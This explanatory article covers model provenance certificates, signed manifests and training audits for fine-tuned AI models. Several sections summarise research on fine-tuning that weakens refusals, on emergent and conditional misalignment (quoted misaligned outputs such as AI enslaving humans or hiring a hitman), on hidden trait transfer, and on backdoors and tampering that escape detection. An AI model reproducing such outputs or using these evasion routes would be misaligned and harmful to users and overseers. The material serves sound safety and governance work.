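# Model provenance certificates and regulated access to fine-tuning

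## Why a model's origin and later changes matter

A model provenance certificate is a verifiable statement of where an AI model came from and what people have done to it since, tied to one exact copy. Regulated access to fine-tuning means rules on who may train a powerful model further, and under what conditions. Each term covers a range of proposals, some prototypes and a few rules already in force, which differ a good deal in what they require and from whom. They all start from the fact that people routinely alter AI models after the original developer has finished testing them, and an altered model can behave quite differently from the tested version.

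### Models and their derivatives

A language model like the one behind ChatGPT consists mostly of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. A fairly short program combines the weights with a user's text to produce a reply. Training sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the model's output with examples and adjusting the numbers slightly. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model, copy it and continue training it.

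Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of data. A company might do it to make a model better at medical questions, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. The model it starts from is the base model, and the result is a derivative. Developers also make derivatives by merging models, which means averaging their weights, or by compressing a model, which means storing each weight with fewer digits. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and add a small file of extra ones, so a derivative can consist of two files from different sources.

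The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, usually through a repository such as Hugging Face. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports about 2,700 models there tagged as derivatives of just four small base models. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers reach it through a service. Some developers of closed models also sell fine-tuning. The customer uploads examples, and the developer runs the training and hosts the result, so the customer never holds the weights. A developer can withdraw a closed model when something goes wrong, but nobody can recall the downloaded copies of an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI rolling back an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively.

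### Techniques for checking a claim about a model

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing one weight in a model file produces an entirely different string, and with a sound hash function, nobody has a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Comparing hashes therefore shows whether two files are identical, but not how they differ or whether the difference matters.

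A digital signature ties a statement to the holder of a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed and that nobody has edited the statement since. (People can sign falsehoods, a limit that comes up again and again with certificates.)

Secure hardware shields a running program even from the machine's owner. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of what software ran and on what inputs. A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker verify a claim about secret data without seeing the data, so a developer could in principle prove how it trained a model while keeping the weights private. Casper and colleagues think such proofs currently require too much computation to be practical for large training runs.

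Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Lawmakers use it as a rough stand-in for how powerful the model is. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts the thresholds for disclosing safety risks at 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in California's law on frontier models.

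### A safety test covers one set of weights

Before release, a careful developer measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, gives false answers or helps with dangerous tasks. The results describe only the weights the developer tested. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to powerful models, states that a model that passed can have derivatives that would have failed, and that no mechanism ensures anyone evaluates them before use.

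Some people modify a model to remove its safeguards. Less obviously, modifications can also weaken safeguards unintentionally. In an early demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues found that training models on an ordinary set of instructions and answers, with no harmful examples, made them more willing to comply with harmful requests.

In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model from Meta on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The share of requests it refused on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. Its score on medical exam questions fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a buyer who checked only that score would have missed the drop in refusals.

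The same team fine-tuned four models on up to five kinds of harmless data each, producing sixteen derivatives, and fifteen of them refused less often than the model they came from. Training on code lowered one model's average refusal rate by 0.3 percentage points and another's by 64.5. The team ran each combination only once, with one training recipe, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the spread is a good reason not to guess a derivative's safety from the subject of its training data.

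Fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared fourteen medical models with their general-purpose counterparts, using 270 harmful instructions to a simulated hospital robot. Seven of the fourteen carried out fewer of the instructions than their counterparts, the number expected by chance. Other medical comparisons found worse results after fine-tuning. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, fine-tuning lowered the safety score of Alibaba's Qwen3 model from 5.60 to 4.50 at one size and from 6.40 to 4.85 at a larger one. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports biased judgments in 13 of 40 pairs of cases that differed in the patient's demographic details, up from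 6 before fine-tuning.

Part of the disagreement comes from how safety is measured. One of the medical derivatives that Seth and colleagues made refused 79.5% of the requests in one standard collection and 22.1% in another. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) likewise found that conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the choice of test and evaluator, and that automated judges are unreliable when a fine-tuned model replies incoherently. A claim that a model passed a safety test therefore means little unless it specifies both the test and the weights.

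### Emergent misalignment

These results all concern weakened safeguards. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on one narrow task made it behave badly on unrelated subjects, a stranger effect that they called emergent misalignment. The journal version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), restates the first experiment and adds new ones.

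The team took 6,000 requests for help with programming and paired each with code that contained a security hole but no comment or warning about it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on these pairs. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests. The team then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored the answers for harm, and the team discarded incoherent ones. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, including a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that someone tired of their husband hire a hitman. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

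Three controls narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough by itself. Training on the same insecure code also did not produce it when the user had asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching. The team inferred that the apparent intent behind the answers matters, as well as their content. The third control, a model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, did comply but did not turn hostile on harmless questions. The insecure-code models mostly still refused explicit harmful requests, so an emergently misaligned model could score well on a test that counts refusals.

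Training data can also cause misalignment without looking harmful to a human reader. In a later experiment, the team instructed a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers. Its continuations often included figures such as 666 and 911. The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the numbers alone, without the instructions. Misalignment appeared again, most strongly when the test questions had the same format as the training data.

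Researchers dispute how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the first team chose its original eight questions after the fact because they gave interesting answers. On 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, compared with 20% on the original eight. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then repeated the insecure-code training on twelve open-weight models with two random starting points each. Only two models became misaligned both times, and each had more than 200 billion weights.

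They also found that most of the damage came late in training. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill the training was meant to teach. Betley and colleagues had concluded the opposite after finding no clean stopping point in a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, but the newer evidence covers more models and is the better guide. Early stopping helps only if the modifier tests for misalignment during training, and a firm that wants a better medical assistant may not know to do this.

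Two further studies give reason to treat the headline rates with care. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open-weight models and thirteen training sets on eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. Derivatives with nearly the same overall rate misbehaved in quite different ways. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, which reported the original finding, also acknowledges in its discussion that these tests may not predict practical harm.

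*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the most telling follow-up for provenance, shows that a model can look repaired and still misbehave. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, under 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. But when the model was asked to format its answers as Python code, which resembled the training material, 22.3% were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. Training on up to 10,000 examples of good conduct after the insecure code did not remove the problem. The teaching control from the original study, at least with GPT-4.1, also misbehaved when the questions contained cues from its training.

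A tester has little reason to try Python formatting on a question about boredom unless they know that the model was trained on insecure code.

A model's history can matter even when its training data look clean. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 write sequences of numbers, removed every number with a negative association, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest. About 10% of the fresh copy's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate in the controls. Traits passed between models this way only when they had the same base model or closely matched ones. Inspecting the numbers would not have revealed the danger, but a record of which model wrote them, and of that model's base, might have. The researchers suggest that safety evaluations may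 need to examine the origins of models and data as well as behaviour.

### What the two tools are for

A provenance certificate is meant to identify a model and record what was done to it. At a minimum, it would contain the hash of the weights, the name of the base model, a list of later changes and the signature of whoever vouches for that list. It could also record which safety tests someone ran on those exact weights. Its purpose is to stop people from presenting one model's test results as another's, not to certify that the model is safe.

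Current practice falls well short of that. Chae and colleagues found that 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had a model card, a page where the developer describes the model. But the cards rarely disclosed in any standard form how other models had shaped the model, for example by generating its training data. Casper and colleagues found no mention of provenance methods in the technical reports of ten widely downloaded open-weight models from 2025, though developers may use such methods without reporting them.

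An access rule determines who may change a model. The developer of a closed model can set such a rule for its own fine-tuning service. A licence can attach conditions to downloaded weights, and a government can require anyone who modifies a model to register, test the result or hold a permit. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) explain in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that responsibility is hard to assign because the original developer cannot foresee every change others will make, and modifiers may know too little about the original model to judge the risk. They also warn that modifiers are numerous and varied, so a rule that suits a large company could overburden a small one.

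### The hospital supplier

In a hypothetical case, a small supplier downloads an open-weight model whose developer has published good safety results. The supplier fine-tunes the model on several thousand consultation records, compresses it to run on cheaper machines, and sells it to a hospital as an assistant for ward staff. The sales brochure quotes the original developer's safety results. Nobody has lied outright, but the hospital is running modified weights that nobody has tested for safety.

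Suppose first that the hospital insists on a certificate. Its technicians check that the hash of the file they received matches the one in the certificate. They learn from the certificate that the supplier fine-tuned and then compressed the downloaded model, and that the safety results in the brochure are for a model with a different hash. The hospital can then ask for new tests before the assistant reaches a ward. If the original developer later announces a flaw in the base model, the hospital will know that its assistant may be affected. If the assistant gives dangerous advice, investigators can start with the model's recorded history.

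Yet the certificate prevents nothing by itself. An incompetent supplier can accurately describe a badly made model, and a dishonest one can sign a certificate that leaves out half the training data. A hospital in a hurry may not ask for a certificate, and a supplier can do without one unless a buyer or regulator requires it.

Now suppose there is an access rule but no certificate. The rule requires anyone who fine-tunes a model for clinical use to repeat the safety tests before selling it. A conscientious supplier would find the drop in refusals and repair or abandon the model. But this supplier has already downloaded the weights, and no one can stop it from fine-tuning them. The rule can be enforced only at the point of sale, where an inspector has to establish that the model has been modified. The supplier might say that it sells the original unchanged, or hand over test results from an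 earlier version. Without a record that ties the results to the weights on the hospital's machines, the inspector has to rely mostly on the supplier's word.

If the model were closed, the supplier would have to send its consultation records to the developer's fine-tuning service. The developer could check who the customer is, screen the records, test the derivative and refuse to host it. Nobody has that kind of control over a downloaded file. The hospital, however, would see only a service that returns text. It would have no file to hash, and unless the developer or the supplier gave it evidence it could check, it would not know which derivative was answering its nurses, or whether last month's tests were run on the same one.

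## Signed records of where a model came from

The hospital in the example wanted a record that it could check against the file on its own machines. In April 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues at Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer announced a free tool that makes part of such a record (*Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). They built it through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The tool signs models of any format and size, which ties a set of files to a signer. Recording how those files were made is harder. Several overlapping formats exist for this, but people have little experience using them.

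### Making and checking a certificate

A published model is usually a folder containing several weight files, configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. The publisher starts by computing a hash of every file. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), an industry guide, recommends hashing large models file by file, and the very largest files in portions. The hashing can then run in parallel, and a user who needs only some of the files can check only those.

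The hashes go into a manifest, which lists every file name and its hash. One manifest covers the whole folder because, if each file were signed separately, a downloader could end up with a mix of validly signed files from different versions. The manifest can also name the base model, the training data, the code and the changes. Software then puts the manifest into a fixed order and layout, so the same contents always produce the same bytes, and can compute a single root hash that identifies the whole model.

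The publisher signs the manifest and keeps the signature in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model. The format from OpenSSF (2025) accepts a company's existing keys, a bare key, or "keyless" signing through a service called Sigstore. For keyless signing, the signer logs in with an ordinary account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account for a few minutes. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log that anyone can read and nobody can edit undetected. A company can check the log for signatures in its name that it didn't make.

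The downloader checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. They also have to decide in advance whose signature they expect. Otherwise the check is nearly worthless, because an attacker can validly sign a doctored model under their own name. In the release announced in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the command for verifying a model takes both the signer's identity and the login provider that vouches for it.

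The guide advises publishers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the weights before publication. It advises users to verify the signature after downloading the model and again just before loading it.

The Coalition for Secure AI divides the claims a signer can make into integrity, provenance and property claims. An integrity claim covers only the hashes. A provenance claim also covers the process and the inputs, and would have alerted a tester to the insecure code in the emergent misalignment experiments. A property claim might give a score on a safety test. As of September 2025, the OpenSSF tool handled integrity claims and aimed to support signed provenance claims in later releases.

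### One chain from the base model to the ward

Suppose every party in the hospital's case keeps records, and the supplier hires another firm to do the compression. Each party writes one record that includes the hash of the previous record. The hashes below have four characters instead of the usual 64.

| Record | Hash of the weights | Hash of the parent record | Change and inputs | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
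| 1 (hash 9e10) | a41f | none | Original training, with safety results | Developer |
| 2 (hash 5b77) | 7c09 | 9e10 | Fine-tuning on consultation records (hash d5b2) | Supplier |
| 3 (hash c306) | e2d8 | 5b77 | Compression, with program version and settings | Compression firm |

The hospital hashes the file it received, gets e2d8, and finds that value in record 3, which carries the compression firm's valid signature. Record 3 gives its parent's hash as 5b77. The hospital fetches record 2, hashes it, gets 5b77, and repeats the procedure for record 1. It now knows that the developer's safety results are for a41f, the version two changes before the one it received.

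If someone swaps the weights after signing, the first comparison fails. If the supplier later edits record 2 to remove one of its datasets, the old signature no longer matches. Signing the edited record again does not help, because its hash has changed and record 3 still points to the old one, 5b77. The supplier would have to persuade the compression firm to reissue its record too, and the public log would still hold the originals.

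A missing record is easy to notice. Without record 2, the hospital sees a validly signed file whose parent it cannot find. It knows who compressed the model but nothing about the original model, so it has no grounds for relying on the developer's tests.

The main difficulty is false records. If the compression firm, through carelessness or at the supplier's request, names record 1 as the parent and leaves out the fine-tuning, every signature will still be valid and every hash will still match. The hospital will see what looks like a compressed copy of a well-tested model. The hashes link the records to one another and to the files, but they can't confirm that the records describe what was actually done.

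*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes linked records much like these, running from the training data to the model's individual answers. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. The draft has one author, carried an expiry date of 2 October 2026, and has no official status as a standard.

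### Rebuilding a compressed model

An outsider could catch the false parent in record 3 by compressing a41f again and comparing the result with e2d8. This takes much less computation than repeating any training, but proving that the stated training took place is a separate problem. Programmers already check ordinary software by rebuilding it and comparing the results. After a decade of work, more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a free operating system, are identical when its testers build them twice under different conditions.

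Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied whether the same check works for models. They took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for compressed models that people run on their own computers. Two had no weights in that format. For each of the other 198, they looked for everything a stranger would need to repeat the compression exactly: the full-precision weights, the version of the compression program, the calibration file (statistics on which weights matter most) and the build environment (the compiler, processor type and settings used to build the program).

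None of the 198 repositories recorded enough information, partly because the file format has no field for the build environment. On a generous count, 148 repositories made the weights and any calibration file available, and 19 model cards gave the version of the program.

The computing environment can change the weights. The program divides the weights into small blocks and searches for the best scale factor for each. Some processors multiply and add in one operation, which rounds slightly differently from doing the two separately. When two scale factors are nearly tied, this difference can change which one the program picks, and therefore which numbers it stores. Liu and Tsai compressed the same model on two types of computer, and the results differed for three of four compression types. A compiler setting that switches off the combined operation made all four match. With that setting, the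 model did 0.06% worse on a standard measure of text prediction, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. As of September 2026, the setting was not the program's default.

The researchers then tried to rebuild eight published files from four repositories. Using only what the model cards disclosed, they reproduced one. They reproduced seven on an ordinary PC processor after adding the publisher's recipe, which sets how precisely to store each part of the model, and using a build without the combined operation. The eighth came from an older version of the program and never matched. The missing information would fit on a few lines of a model card, except for the calibration file, which publishers have to supply in its exact form with its hash. When the researchers recomputed a calibration file from the same text, none of its 186 entries came out identical, and using the recomputed file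 changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of numbers.

A rebuilt model that nearly matches the original could still have been tampered with. Sharif's draft also tolerates small differences. It records how far each layer of the compressed model departs from the original and recommends that users reject large departures. But Liu and Tsai altered the numbers for a single word by amounts too small for their statistical tests to detect, and the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". A second attempt with another prompt worked and a third failed, but an exact comparison would have detected the changes in all three.

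Even an exact match doesn't guarantee that the compressed model behaves well, because an attacker can prepare full-precision weights that behave well until someone compresses them. A rebuild would still match, since the compression was done as claimed.

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever compresses a model should sign a manifest of all the inputs. Independent volunteers would rebuild the file and post signed reports of a match or mismatch to a public log. Ordinary users would only need to look up the result. The parts exist, but nobody has combined them into a working service for models.

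### Formats for the record

The hospital could receive its record in any of several formats. They can hold many of the same facts, but differ more in how much an outsider can check.

C2PA, a coalition best known for labelling the origin of photographs and video, has adapted its signed labels to models. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* treats the base model and the fine-tuning data as two "ingredients" of a fine-tuned model, each with a hash. If the developer saves versions during training, each version's label can identify the previous one. The signer can also attach an attestation of the hardware and software that produced the model.

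The guidance is less clear when fine-tuning produces a separate file of extra weights, called an adapter. A publisher may describe the adapter and its base model as one fine-tuned model or as two models working together, and C2PA has not yet settled how to represent the second case. Two publishers could therefore describe the same system differently, making their records harder for software to compare.

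A bill of materials is a list of the components in a piece of software. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for models, datasets, licences and lineage. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, others can check these lists to see whether their own software contains it. The lists are not necessarily tamper-proof. According to C2PA's guidance, SPDX 2.3 files are unsigned, so an attacker who changes a model can also change the hash in its bill of materials.

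Governments have begun to describe what such a list should contain. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) drew up guidelines between August 2025 and February 2026 and published them in May. According to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the guidelines cover hashes, licences, model lineage, training properties and the origin of datasets, and supplement the ordinary software bill of materials.

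The guidelines call these "minimum elements", but Friedman and Leiserson (2026) object in *Driving AI Transparency* that a list of 48 optional fields sets no minimum. They also find some fields, such as "security controls", too open-ended for different organisations to fill in consistently. They propose a shorter list that suppliers could complete today. That seems the better starting point, since a buyer can hardly insist on a field that suppliers interpret differently.

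All of these depend on somebody writing down what happened, often after the fact. *AI Model Passport* (Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that records this information during development. It logs how researchers prepared the data, which settings they trained with and how they validated the result, and gives the model an identity that others can verify. Several institutions used it in ProCAncer-I, a European project on prostate cancer imaging, and the team demonstrated it on a model that outlines lesions, with data from more than 14,300 patients. The passport covers only the model that the researchers finally selected, because recording every training run would take too much storage, so a reader cannot see how many attempts they discarded.

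*Atlas* (2025) takes a similar approach and records changes to data and models close to where they occur. It treats OpenSSF's signing tool as a possible component that would need additional mechanisms to track a model's full lineage.

| Format | What it records | What a valid record proves | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF model signing | Hash of every file | The signer vouched for these exact files | In use |
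| C2PA guidance for models | Files, base model and training data, with hashes | The signer vouched for the files and the stated ingredients | Published guidance |
| SPDX and CycloneDX | Models, datasets, licences, lineage | Nothing about authenticity unless someone signs the list | Established formats, early practice for AI |
| G7 Cybersecurity Working Group elements | 48 suggested fields | Nothing by itself, since it is a list of contents | Voluntary guidance |
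| AI Model Passport | Data preparation, training and validation | Which model the log belongs to, if one trusts the institution that kept it | Working tool in medical research |
| Sharif's draft | Linked records from training data to answers | Each signer vouched for one link | One person's proposal |

### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a key or account vouched for these exact files and any accompanying statements, but it does not prove that the statements are true or that the model is safe.

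A signature is still useful because it makes a lie traceable to the signer. The Coalition for Secure AI describes a system in which users decide which signers to trust and stop trusting any who turn out to have lied. This should work fairly well for a large company that could lose customers, but it works much less well for an anonymous account that can return the next day under another name. Deciding which identities deserve trust is partly a matter for official registration.

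The guide acknowledges that signing guarantees nothing about a model's performance, fairness or robustness. But its suggestion that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" goes too far, because if the hospital's assistant harms a patient, the supplier's signature on the faulty weights is strong evidence of who supplied them.

Apache Sourcelume, a project for publishing structured records of training data, lets a model's producer mark its disclosure as complete, partial or undisclosed. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) explains that Sourcelume publishes producers' claims in a common form at a permanent address so that other people can check them, but does not judge whether the claims are true.

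### The promotion gate

A record helps only if it is checked before the model runs. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a "promotion gate", an automatic checkpoint that every outside model must pass before an organisation trains, fine-tunes or deploys it.

The gate checks that the files are in a format that cannot run hidden code when they load. It verifies any signatures and provenance records, and scans the files and accompanying software for known dangers. It then allows the model, blocks it or quarantines it for a person to examine, and records the reasons. The gate does not automatically reject unsigned models. The team assumes that many models will arrive without trustworthy records, so the gate falls back on safe loading and scanning, and quarantines models with too little evidence.

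In the worked case, a team downloads a model from a public repository. The model has no signing identity, and its file format allows code to run when it is loaded. The gate quarantines the model and lists possible fixes, such as repackaging the files or supplying a signature. If the organisation has a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspect software, it can load the model there. An unexpected attempt to contact the internet would change the quarantine to a block.

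The gate has no measured results so far. The paper is a four-page position statement with a plan to measure how many kinds of attack the gate covers, how long it delays a model and how often it stops harmless ones. Coverage would be measured as the share of attack steps at which at least one rule fires, which is weaker than the share of attacks the gate stops. The team acknowledges that scanning cannot fully detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. The harder problem in practice may be the number of models quarantined. While most open models lack signed histories, a strict gate would quarantine most of what staff want to use. Staff would soon ask for exceptions, which the team plans to count.

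The closest thing to a test comes from *BadEngram* (2026), a study of backdoors in the memory components of some language models. The researchers wrote a program that checks a signed manifest before loading a model. The program accepted an intact full-size model, then rejected it after the researchers installed their backdoor, flagging exactly the six blocks of weights they had changed. A check of the memory table alone would have missed the attack, which leaves that table untouched. The test covered only one model and one attack, and it does not show what delays or false alarms to expect in daily use. The researchers also note that their check cannot catch a model that was already malicious when its maker signed it.

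### Adoption, and what gets lost on the way

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI, which calls NGC the first major model hub to do this at scale. A company can do this easily for a catalogue it controls, but Hugging Face held about 1.9 million models from publishers of every kind in August 2025. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which included Hugging Face, found that requiring signatures increases their number and that dedicated tools improve their quality. Those tools now exist, so on that evidence, a signing requirement is the main thing missing.

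Unsigned documentation is also thin. Chae and colleagues examined the cards of 500 models and found that only 75.2% had any fields on safety, which often contained general warnings with no description of what anyone had tested. The number of downloads did not predict how thorough the documentation was, while the identity of the developer was a much better predictor.

Even good documentation tends to disappear as people modify a model and pass it on, which Chae and colleagues call documentation decay. There is better evidence of this for licence notices than for safety documents. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, traced 124,278 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. This required models with some stated origin, and they could connect only 39,942 of 152,246 models to a named dataset, even counting datasets named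 only for an ancestor. The 152,246 were models with at least one "like" from a user, plus their ancestors.

The team then looked at works under permissive licences, which let anyone reuse them if they pass on the licence text and copyright notice. Of the models labelled with such a licence, 95.8% lacked the licence text. Where a dataset had complete notices, 27.59% of the models trained on it preserved them. Where a model had complete notices, only 5.75% of the applications built on it did. Safety results are longer than these required text files and usually voluntary, so they probably survive no better, though the study did not count them.

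How much this matters depends on how long the chains are. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face to models that have been modified at least twice, like the hospital's. The users of these models are the furthest from the original tests. Hugging Face (2026) reports that individuals and small groups who compress, adapt and redistribute other people's models now determine a meaningful part of what typical users can run. They probably have the least time for paperwork, which is an argument for software that fills in the record automatically.

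### Stolen keys and revocation

Everything above assumes that only the rightful owner can sign. Someone who steals a company's long-lived key can sign a doctored model as that company, and every check will pass. Short-lived certificates reduce this danger, since a key that expires within minutes is of little use to a thief. But a thief who takes over the account behind the certificate can request new ones. The false signatures will appear in the public log, but someone has to check the log to notice them.

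Sharif's draft divides the risk among three levels of key. A root key, kept in tamper-resistant hardware, lasts for years and signs the keys below it. Keys for signing models last for months, and keys for signing a model's answers last for days or weeks. Sharif acknowledges that a thief with the root key could forge the entire chain, and recommends requiring several people to act together to use that key.

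If a key leaks, its owner has to revoke it by announcing that nobody should trust it any longer. In the draft, the provider deletes the key from a public list and posts a signed notice, and users must reject anything signed with that key. The draft specifies this procedure only for the lowest-level keys, which sign answers. A stolen key for signing models is harder to deal with because its owner has probably used it for years of legitimate releases. A dated entry in a public log lets users keep trusting signatures from before the theft, if someone knows when the theft happened. Otherwise the owner has to sign everything again. If the hash of a parent record covers the record's signature as well as its contents, signing again also breaks the link to every derivative further down.

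Revoking a key is also different from withdrawing a model. If the developer in the example finds a dangerous flaw in a41f, the signature remains valid, because the developer did sign those files. The developer has to publish a separate warning, and the supplier and the hospital have to look for it. A hospital that checked the certificate only at installation and keeps its assistant off the internet could easily miss both the warning and the news of a stolen key.

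## Proving how a model was trained or altered

The compression firm could leave the fine-tuning out of the chain of signed records, and every signature would still be valid. The hospital needs evidence about the training itself to catch that lie.

A training claim is that someone started from weights W, ran a specified program with specified settings and data, and ended with weights W′. In principle, anyone could check this by repeating the run, but that takes as much compute as the original training, requires access to the data, and usually produces slightly different weights. Researchers have developed three kinds of evidence that take less compute to check. A verifier can recompute a sample of the run, secure hardware can attest to it, or the trainer can supply a zero-knowledge proof. A newer method, Fine-Tuning Integrity, proves only how far W′ is from W, regardless of how the model was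 trained.

### Recomputing part of the run

Training proceeds in steps, each of which adjusts the weights using one batch of examples. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Hengrui Jia and colleagues, describes a way to verify these steps. The trainer saves complete copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and records which examples it used between them. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and accepts the interval if the result is close enough to the saved copy. To save time, the verifier checks only the intervals in which the weights changed most.

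One aim of proof-of-learning was to expose model thieves. A thief has the final weights but not the path that led to them, and the team behind the scheme argued that inventing a convincing path would be hard. Fang and colleagues disagreed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). Their attacks start by drawing a straight line from random weights to the stolen ones and using points along it as checkpoints. The scheme is vulnerable because it accepts checkpoints that are only "close enough". Xia, Xu and Wang point out in *ReplayAudit* (2026) that a cheat can stay within the tolerance at every comparison while the small shifts accumulate.

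The tolerance is needed because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps only three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware, so the results of two honest runs of the same program gradually diverge.

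Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a language model of 1.61 billion weights with software that adds numbers in the same order and rounds them the same way on every supported machine. Checks of the training therefore don't need to allow for small numerical differences. The team published the training data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step, so anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary PC or an Apple computer and see whether the result matches to the last bit. No single PC could repeat the whole run, so the team wants many volunteers to check a few steps each.

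The software was about five times slower than standard tools on the six servers that trained the model. Partly for that reason, the team used roughly a tenth as much text as the makers of a comparable open model, and the team's model does worse on benchmarks. The method also suits only developers willing to publish everything.

Xia and colleagues apply exact recomputation to fine-tuning that a client pays an outside provider to do. The provider uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains an adapter instead of the whole model. The provider records every step, saves regular checkpoints, and seals the records with a hash. The auditor picks random steps only after the records are sealed, so the provider cannot know in advance which steps will be checked. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the preceding checkpoint, repeats the training on the same type of hardware, and requires the result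 to match exactly.

In the main test, the team fine-tuned a model of 7 billion weights for 100 steps and planted three frauds, two false entries in the records and one skipped update. The auditor drew a sample of ten steps, accepted the first seven, and stopped at the eighth, where the provider had reported no change in the weights but the recomputation showed a change. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. Separate checks aimed at the other two frauds caught both. Making the training exactly repeatable slowed it by 13% to 50% at this size, and the slowdown was greatest for the longest texts. In other trials, the team repeated 2,100 steps exactly on models of up to 14 billion weights.

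An auditor who checks a random sample of training steps can miss the bad ones, and better software cannot change that. If the provider cheats on k of 200 steps and the auditor picks 10 at random, the chance of picking at least one bad step is 1 − C(200 − k, 10) / C(200, 10), where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. This is 41% for ten bad steps, 23% for five and 5% for one. The auditor also repeats the steps between the checkpoint and the chosen step, which raised the chance of detection with five bad steps from 23% to 55% in the team's runs. But the auditor would need to choose 180 of the 200 steps to have a 90% chance of picking a single bad step directly. This matters because, as Donaghy and colleagues note, a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor.

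Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds of detecting fraud by checking mainly the steps with unusual figures in the provider's records. This cut the audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the provider had quadrupled the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, at some steps. It increased the audit time by 38% where the provider had skipped updates, because those steps did not stand out. The team also set the sample sizes knowing where the frauds were, which a real auditor would not know.

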